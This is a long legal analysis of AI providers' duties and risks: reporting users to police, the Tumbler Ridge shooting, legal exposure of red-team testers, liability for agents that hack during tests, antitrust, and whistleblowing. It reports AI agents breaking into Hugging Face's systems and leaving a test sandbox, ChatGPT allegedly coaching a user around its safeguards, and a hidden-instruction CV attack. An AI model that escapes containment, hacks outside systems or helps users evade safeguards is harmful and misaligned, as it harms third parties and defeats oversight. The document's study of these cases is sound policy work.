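US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they know of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to police. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires the report "as soon as reasonably possible" after a provider gains actual knowledge of an apparent offence. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and enticement, so a provider may have to report a user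 who describes grooming a particular child, even if the user uploads no image.

The provider must preserve the reported content for one year, up from 90 days before 2024. A company that normally deletes prompts after 30 days therefore needs a way to exempt reported files. For a service with at least 100 million monthly users, PolicyRisk gives the maximum fine for knowingly failing to report as $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for a later one. Another section of the code limits lawsuits over the reporting itself, so companies that fear liability mostly have reason to report.

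If the statute also required companies to search for the material, a court might treat them as agents of the state, and the constitutional limits on police searches would then apply to their scans.

### The emergency exception

For threats of violence, the main US statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally bars services open to the public from disclosing the contents of users' messages, and users can sue over violations. One exception lets a provider disclose messages to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay (text published by FindLaw). A company that acts in good faith is protected even if it turns out to be wrong, but nothing requires a company to use the exception.

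The exception covers only messages relating to the emergency, so a company should not hand over a user's whole history. It also covers only disclosures to government, so a company can't use it to send the messages to a threatened ex-partner. The Act defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local body. Read literally, this definition prevents an American company from using the exception to send a Canadian user's chats straight to the Canadian police. The company could give them to the FBI to pass on, or rely on consent in its terms of service. Account details such as a name and e-mail address are easier to share with the Canadian police, because the Act's limits on disclosing them apply mainly when the recipient is a US authority.

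Without an emergency or consent, the company usually has to wait for a warrant. Another exception lets it give police text that it "inadvertently obtained" and that concerns a crime, but "inadvertently" hardly describes how a misuse classifier finds the text it was built to find. If a user confesses to last year's burglary, the company probably isn't allowed to volunteer the conversation.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

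The Act applies to services that let people send and receive messages, and to services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot that keeps a user's conversation history fits the second category fairly well. A lawyers' panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots are likely to fit both categories. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, found that a Homeland Security agent's affidavit also appeared to treat OpenAI as covered by the Act (Stanford CIS, 2026).

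The argument against applying the Act is that it protects data held for storage or processing only if the provider may not access it for other purposes. A California appeals court ruled that Meta and Snap fall outside the Act because they can access and use their customers' information, according to Law360's *Meta, Snap Can't Ignore Murder Case Subpoenas, Court Says*. That reasoning would probably also exclude a chatbot company that trains on its users' conversations. The case went to the state's supreme court. Federal courts need not follow a state court's reading of a federal statute, so a provider should assume that the Act applies.

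Congress imposed the duty to report child abuse images on the same two categories of service that the Act covers, so a chatbot company outside the Act might, oddly, have no duty to report those images either.

### European law

A provider in the EU needs a lawful basis under the GDPR to tell police about a user. One basis, vital interests, covers disclosures necessary to protect someone's life, whether the user's or someone else's. A provider could rely on it if a user writes that he is on his way to a named address with a knife. It does not suit routine sharing, because the Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that a social network cannot rely on vital interests in an abstract and preventive way.

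The same judgment limits the legitimate interests basis, because the Court did not accept that a commercial company has, in principle, its own interest in sharing information with police to prevent crime. The hiring firm would have a better argument if an applicant threatened one of its recruiters, since protecting staff is part of running a business. Chats about violence also often contain health data, which the vital-interests exception for sensitive data covers only when the person concerned is incapable of consenting.

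The EU's Digital Services Act may require a report. Article 18 obliges hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The crime has to be likely but not imminent. It is unclear whether a chatbot is a hosting service, though one that stores conversations at its users' request arguably is. If it is, the provider can rely on a legal obligation as its legal basis for reporting, which avoids the problem with legitimate interests.

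### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to the Canadian broadcaster CKOM.

OpenAI flagged the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities" the June before the shooting, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided against it and banned the account. Its threshold for referring a user to police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it said it had seen no credible or imminent planning, according to AJC's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting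 Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a second account only after the RCMP had named her. Banning a worrying user without telling anyone is an odd compromise even when the ban works, because the company can no longer monitor the person and the danger remains.

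OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, it described "immediate steps" it was taking and said it would have informed the police if those steps had been in place in time. Since OpenAI maintains that it saw no credible or imminent planning in June 2025, its new threshold for contacting police must be lower than the old one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

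Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. According to Israel National News, police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. So they had good reason to worry, and the attack still happened. But this history is also the best argument for a report, because a chat that looks like fantasy to a reviewer in San Francisco means more to an officer who has taken guns out of the writer's house.

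### The therapist's duty to warn

The victims and their families are also suing OpenAI in California, and part of the dispute is about a rule for therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The state later narrowed the duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can now meet that duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

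On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). No court appears to have extended that duty to a chatbot company.

OpenAI's argument is fairly strong on the therapist rule itself. A therapist is trained to assess patients and can question them, while a chatbot company sees text that may be fiction. The narrowed rule also requires an identifiable victim, which a violent scenario may not have. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI did consider this account, so they are not asking it to read every chat. But if a court accepted that reply, companies would have a reason to review fewer accounts.

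The plaintiffs also have an argument that does not depend on *Tarasoff*. California generally requires a special relationship only when a defendant failed to protect someone from a danger it did not help to create. *Parliament to address AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026) cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised her how to get around its safeguards. If the plaintiffs prove something like that, ordinary negligence could apply. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT turned down over 1,800 of her requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures help OpenAI defend what ChatGPT told her, but they help much less against the failure-to-warn claim, because each refusal was also a warning sign.

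### Sending the user to a crisis service

A provider can also direct the user to help without disclosing anything to anyone. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires this of companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and it must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or business operations, such as the hiring assistant.

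Operators must publish the protocol. Starting in July 2027, they must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not require operators to tell police or family about a user, and its crisis protocol does not cover threats to other people.

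Canada is considering a broader version in Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone else. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. The existing federal privacy statute allows, but does not require, disclosure without consent when an emergency threatens someone's life. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that Parliament has set no clear framework for what AI companies must do when their systems detect danger.

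Canada's Bill C-34 would require an operator to disclose its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and the number of notifications it made, but would not require it to notify them. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the bill as a response to Tumbler Ridge, and this requirement as a duty of transparency instead of a duty to report. Under the bill, OpenAI could still have made the same decision in June 2025, but it would have had to publish any criteria it had.

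British Columbia's attorney general wants changes to the Criminal Code as well. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by The Canadian Press, thinks the bill together with existing offences would be enough. The bill is still in committee, which will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### Where to set the threshold

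Even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people when real threats are rare. In an example with invented figures, a chatbot has 100 million users, and in a given month one in a million, or 100 people, is seriously planning to hurt someone and reveals it in a chat. The classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers then read the flagged chats and apply one of two standards. Under the lower standard, they report 80% of the real threats they see and 2% of the harmless users. Under the stricter one, they report 30% of the real threats and 0.05% of the harmless users.

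| Rule for reporting to police | Real threats reported | Innocent people reported | Innocent people per real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged user | 90 | 100,000 | 1,111 |
| Reviewer thinks the threat could be serious | 72 | 2,000 | 28 |
| Reviewer finds a credible and imminent threat | 27 | 50 | 2 |

Compared with the strict rule, the middle rule would report 45 more real threats and 1,950 more innocent people, or 43 innocent people for each additional threat. Nobody knows how many users are dangerous, and the results depend heavily on that number. If only ten were, the middle rule would report 278 innocent people per real threat. Spending ten minutes reviewing each flagged user would take about 16,700 hours a month, or 119 full-time reviewers.

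Supporters of a lower threshold can point out that a mistaken report may lead to a frightening visit from the police, while a missed one may lead to several deaths. If police could stop one in ten of the 45 additional threats, the middle rule would prevent four or five attacks a month. An imminence test is also badly suited to attacks that people plan over a long period, and eight months passed between OpenAI's flag and the shooting.

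Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, raises a civil-liberties objection in the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*. He argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue would push companies to monitor more chats and send wrongly flagged ones to the police. He says officers could then read private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see, and users would avoid asking about crime, extremism or their own mental health.

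He overstates what the bill requires, because a chatbot can interrupt a conversation automatically without storing it or showing it to anyone. But his point about incentives is sound, particularly for people in distress. Someone with violent thoughts who expects the chatbot to call the police may tell nobody. Armed officers arriving at the home of a mentally ill person can also cause the death that the report was meant to prevent.

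The stricter rule fits US law better. Under the middle rule, only about one report in 29 concerns a real threat. A company that knows this will struggle to claim a good-faith belief that each case is an emergency requiring disclosure without delay. OpenAI's old threshold closely followed the statute's wording, which may be one reason OpenAI chose it. A company that wants to report earlier needs clear consent from users in its terms of service, or a change in the law.

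A provider can make fewer mistaken reports without waiting for a threat to become imminent. It could have a specialist in violence assessment read the doubtful cases, and look for repeated signals over several weeks, such as a named target combined with attempts to obtain a weapon. When it reports a user, it should send the relevant messages and state its doubts, so that the police do not mistake a classifier's score for evidence of a plan. If only a business customer can read the logs, its contract with the provider should name someone at the customer who can read the messages and call the police at any hour.

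## Outside testing and sharing safety findings

Outside researchers discovered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, and no company's own staff can find every failure. But an outsider who tests a deployed AI system can face claims under hacking law, copyright law and the provider's terms of service for a single test. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that, as a result, many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

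### Hacking law and independent testers

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The computer's owner can also sue, usually only after losing at least $5,000 within a year. Anyone may use a public chatbot, so the dispute is about whether a tester who uses it in a forbidden way has exceeded authorised access.

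The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database did not exceed his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even if his reason was bad. Security researchers were relieved, but Pfefferkorn notes in *America’s Anti-Hacking Laws Pose a Risk to National Security* that they still face some uncertainty. One reason is that the Court did not decide whether a contract alone can set the limits of access. A federal judge had already ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that researchers would not violate the Act merely by creating fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, even though the sites' terms prohibited it.

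Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act had long been controversial, partly because of Aaron Swartz, an activist who took his own life in 2013 while facing prison for downloading academic papers (Insurance Journal, 2022). The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It also defines research in terms of security flaws, so it covers testing whether a hiring assistant leaks applicants' files much more clearly than testing whether it scores women lower.

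Suppose a researcher sends the hiring firm 200 pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. After *Van Buren* and *Sandvig*, a US court is unlikely to call this hacking. Now suppose one CV contains a hidden instruction telling the agent to forward other applicants' files. An article in Lawfare argues that manipulating an AI system can be a cybercrime, but accepts that some manipulation may be legitimate security research. The argument is convincing if the instruction obtains files the researcher has no right to see. Making the agent forward only the invented CVs would demonstrate the same flaw and be much easier to defend.

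EU law requires member states to criminalise intentionally accessing a computer system without right by breaking a security measure, but lets each state decide whether to give researchers a defence. Since 2023, Belgium has let people look for security flaws without the owner's consent if they report them promptly and do no more than necessary. Portugal adopted a similar rule in 2025. Both rules were designed for security flaws, so they may not protect someone testing an AI system for biased or dangerous answers.

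### Copyright law and terms of service

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A court can award $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, so a tester could in theory owe up to $2.5 million if each of 1,000 prompts counted as one act. Every three years, the Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions, one of which already covers good-faith security research. In 2024, researchers requested another for testing AI systems for bias and other harmful outputs, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea.

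The Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption from section 1201. It found that the researchers' main obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove. That reasoning suggests that ordinary prompting may not violate section 1201 at all. But the Office's view does not bind courts, and the next exemptions are not due until October 2027.

Terms of service are probably the most common obstacle to outside testing. Many providers forbid bypassing safeguards or using the service for harmful purposes, and a test for dangerous output can look like both. The provider can close a researcher's account mid-study for breach of contract, although the breach is not a crime. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban is in a weaker legal position, because the provider has explicitly withdrawn permission.

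### What safe harbours cover

More than 350 researchers backed a 2024 call for developers to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. Longpre and Appel's proposal adds a standard report form, rewards for finding flaws, and a centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. Sharing reports matters because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

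Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promise not to take legal action against researchers who report security flaws under published rules. In 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further in one respect, as its signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test a model and publish the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting user data.

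These promises leave large gaps. Many cover security flaws but not biased or harmful answers, and the company usually decides who acted in good faith. The Code's promise most clearly protects evaluators the company has given access to, so it does little for a researcher who has only an ordinary account. A company can also waive only its own legal claims, so if a researcher tests the hiring assistant, a safe harbour from the model company does not bind the vendor, the hiring firm or a prosecutor.

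Legislators have done little to fill the gaps. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the disclosure project Disclose.io, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten state bills on frontier AI. Michigan's bill would have large developers treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. A cautious developer might then block honest security researchers because their requests closely resemble an attacker's.

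### Testing for child abuse material

The conflict between testing and criminal law is hardest to resolve for child sexual abuse material. Under the EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, the provider of a general image generator needs reasonable and adequate safeguards against producing such material. The most direct way to check these safeguards is to try to defeat them, but a tester who succeeds has created an illegal image.

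US federal law on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and it has no general defence for safety testing. Someone charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. That may protect an engineer who comes across an image by accident, but not one who sets out to measure how often a model produces such images. The law also punishes attempts, so testers need legal advice even if the model's safeguards block every image.

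National law varies within the EU. Germany exempts possession that solely serves professional duties or a task agreed with a competent state body, but it is unclear whether a developer's own safety test qualifies. A provider could therefore break criminal law by thoroughly testing its safeguards, even though inadequate safeguards could breach the AI Act.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers authorise testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations, to check whether a model can produce child abuse images. The power also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Authorised testers are protected from the usual offences if they follow the conditions, but an academic who runs the same test without authorisation commits an offence. A UK authorisation is no defence in the United States or Germany, so a company would have to keep the whole test,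 including the results, in the UK.

The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a US bill introduced in 2025, would limit the liability of developers who follow federal guidance when searching training data for abuse material. This would help remove known images before training, but it would not authorise anyone to test what a finished model can produce. Until Congress permits such testing, US developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as refusal rates and training data checks. The UK approach is better, because indirect evidence reveals little about what a determined abuser could get from the model.

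### When a test breaks into someone else's computers

Testers can also cause harm themselves. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed that their models hacked other organisations, mostly during testing (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*; *Media Monitor*, 2026). According to Alston & Bird (2026), a human who knowingly did the same would clearly be committing a crime under the CFAA. But *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds that hacking law consistently assumes a human intended the break-in.

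The Act's main offences combine different mental states:

| Offence | What the defendant must have done | Mental state for any damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, § 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | No damage needed |
| Intentional damage, § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly caused the transmission of code or commands | Intentional |
| Reckless damage, § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Reckless |
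| Other damage, § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None, but there must be damage and loss |

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, considers the reckless-damage offence the most promising. It argues that a company could be reckless if it disables a capable hacking model's safeguards and leaves the model with a route to the internet. That is a fair description of recklessness, but the offence also requires the access itself to be intentional.

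The cases they cite do not fill this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers. He did not intend the damage, but he wrote the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent the software update that caused the damage. OpenAI's staff told their agents to pass a test, but there is no evidence that anyone told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

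Prosecutors could instead try to attribute the agents' apparent intent to the company. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that reports of the hack would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". That comparison assumes what prosecutors would have to prove. A company can be guilty through an employee because the employee is a person capable of a crime, and no court has decided that an AI agent is. Similarly, under EU law a company can be liable if poor supervision let someone under its authority hack for its benefit, but that someone has to be a person.

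Another argument relies on what the company already knew. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks that only the first company to suffer such an incident can claim it did not know what its agents might do. That argument becomes more persuasive with every incident. When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, its staff already knew that someone had taken control of Artifactory. But knowing that an accident could happen again is different from intending it, and Justice Department guidance requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a company that deliberately avoided learning those facts might still count as knowing them.

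Former prosecutors disagree about bringing charges under existing law. Leonard Bailey, who led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. Michael Zweiback, who led a similar unit in Los Angeles, told Tucker that prosecutors have laws they could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI for hacking, but the FBI's director has suggested focusing on models built with criminal intent. LawAI thinks the CFAA arguably applies. It wants prosecutors to test that argument and Congress to pass a law that explicitly covers reckless developers.

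A civil claim under the CFAA also requires intentional access. A negligence claim does not, but US courts often reject negligence claims when the loss is purely financial. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI.

In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed making both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Any developer that tests for hacking ability has good reason to know this, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is a better question for a court than what the software intended. The "should have known" standard is important because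 without it a developer could protect itself by never testing for hacking ability.

On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's AI agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). It also warned that a broader reading of the Act could make ordinary users criminals (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026)). The ruling offers little protection to a developer whose agents escape from a test, because the developer is also the user and the agents run on its own machines.

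The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other people's websites, because the decision about Perplexity's tool depended on how the tool worked. Following this advice may reduce legal risk, but it could make agents less safe, because a company that routes an agent's traffic through its own servers can monitor the traffic and cut it off.

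Cohen and colleagues recommend that before a company reduces any safeguards, it record the risk assessment, the containment measures and the name of the person who approved them. This can help rebut a claim of recklessness, but a claimant could also use the record as evidence against the company. The record should specify what event will stop the test, because a containment plan is of little use if staff see an agent leave the sandbox and let the test continue.

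### Sharing threats and vulnerabilities with competitors

When one developer discovers a new attack, others need to know about it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Sending a competitor details of a software flaw carries little legal risk under this test, because it reveals nothing about prices or product plans.

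In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts such sharing between companies from federal antitrust law. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, but Congress revived it that November and later extended it until 30 September 2026. The exemption covers information shared after that date only if Congress has renewed the Act again. Information shared before a lapse keeps its protection.

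Even when in force, the exemption covers only cyber threats, not AI risks in general. The flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in Artifactory fits it well, but a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a poison fits badly. The company must also remove personal information unrelated to the threat. In the EU, the company needs a lawful basis under the GDPR to share any account names or internet addresses.

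Many companies seem to share less than the law allows. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He said members had cautiously discussed how to identify "distillation", in which someone trains a model on a competitor's outputs, but antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. In late 2024, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The article's writers advised on a bill to change the law, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem, but the testimony they quote is specific.

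Other evidence is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only released ones. A March 2026 analysis in Lawfare, cited by ICLE, suggested that antitrust concerns might limit work on unreleased systems. Trade secrets and ordinary rivalry could explain the decision to test only released models equally well. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies.

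EU competition law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they meet four conditions, one of which is that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. Sharing a vulnerability will rarely restrict competition, but telling a competitor the affected model's planned launch date might. A company should therefore send the technical facts through its security team and keep sales staff and product plans out of the exchange.

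### Agreements to delay or limit models

An agreement between competitors to delay a product is far riskier. US courts normally treat agreements to limit output as illegal "per se", regardless of the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this rule to a proposal in which a developer would stop work when its model failed a danger test and others would pause work on similar models. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be little antitrust risk, but also little reason to expect the others to stop. A binding agreement with checks and penalties would be more likely to work, but the checks and penalties would also prove that the companies had agreed. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's product.

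Safety is also a weak defence in US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead accepts that a court might see catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

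In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. The case shows that an agreement solely about technology can be illegal, although that agreement made products worse for the public, while an AI pause might protect people. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that companies cannot rely on a general public-interest exception when the object of their agreement is to restrict competition. They must instead meet the four conditions for an exemption in Article 101.

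| What competitors do | Antitrust risk in the US and EU |
|---|---|
| Share details of a flaw or an attack | Low |
| Test each other's released models | Low |
| Test unreleased models | Moderate, because the test may reveal product plans |
| Adopt a common safety test, each deciding how to respond | Usually low or moderate |
| Agree to delay a release or halt development | High |

In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Several executives had publicly supported a slowdown, but those statements alone do not prove an agreement.

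The companies have asked for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause that protects the public would also protect today's leading companies from newcomers.

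A narrower bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), would give companies a defence if they acted in good faith and only to address listed AI security risks. Companies would have to prove that they met these conditions, and notify the Justice Department before any agreed delay. Senator Schiff's office points out that current law protects sharing information about cyber threats but not about AI threats. Agency guidance would be quicker than a statute, but it would not stop private lawsuits.

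*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that companies need not wait for Congress. Federal antitrust law does not apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. California could in principle authorise a pause this way, but it would need officials able to supervise it, and its permission would not affect EU law. A law requiring every developer to stop at a defined danger level would be simpler, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

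### Export controls and classified information

Export law can prevent companies from sharing some safety findings abroad, or even with foreign citizens in the same room. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. Sending a controlled model to a tester in London, or showing its weights to a French engineer in San Francisco, may therefore require a licence. Just Security reports that the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026. A company that relies on foreign evaluators needs a plan for such a change, because a sudden control could halt a test halfway through.

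US and EU controls on hacking tools exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and US controls generally do not cover information that is already public. A tester can therefore usually report a software flaw to a foreign company. The cyber exemptions do not cover a model's answers about chemical or biological weapons, so a report on such answers should describe the type of failure and leave out the dangerous details.

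The rules for nuclear information are stricter still. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never saw a classified document. A private tester may need access to secret information to tell whether a model's answer is accurate, and an accurate answer may itself be secret. Government evaluators with security clearance can make that judgement, but they may be able to tell the company only that its model failed, leaving the company to fix the fault without a full description of it.

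### Staff who talk to evaluators and regulators

Outside testers depend on employees to tell them where to look. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Employees in other roles must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

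The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A person can report internally or go straight to an authority, and an employer that later treats them badly must prove it did so for another reason. But the directive protects reports of breaches of law, while SB 53 also protects reports of serious dangers that break no rule. An engineer worried about an unreleased model might have more protection in California than in Germany, because it is unclear how far the AI Act covers such models.

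A dispute at OpenAI, described in the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), shows a further gap. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

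Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly right, because an employee may have permission to speak to an evaluator but not to share a particular document. METR is a private organisation, and SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. The federal trade secrets statute has the same gap, since it protects confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers about suspected breaches of law. Even if the researchers' account is correct, these laws may not protect what they told METR. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had raised the same danger internally or with the attorney general and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal.

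A company can avoid much of this uncertainty through its contract with the evaluator. The contract should name the employees who may speak freely, list the few subjects that need approval, and let the evaluator report a serious danger to a regulator without the company's consent. Employees should receive the list of subjects in writing before the evaluation starts. Legislators could do more by adding approved evaluators to the recipients to whom employees can make legally protected disclosures, and by requiring those evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential.

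## Updating, restricting or withdrawing a deployed model

If a safety fix changes an already assessed product enough, the AI Act treats the result as a new product that must be assessed again. The Act also requires providers to correct unsafe systems immediately. A provider fixing an urgent fault has to meet both requirements, often for customers who asked for a version that never changes.

### When a fix makes a new product

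Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, oversight, accuracy and security. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

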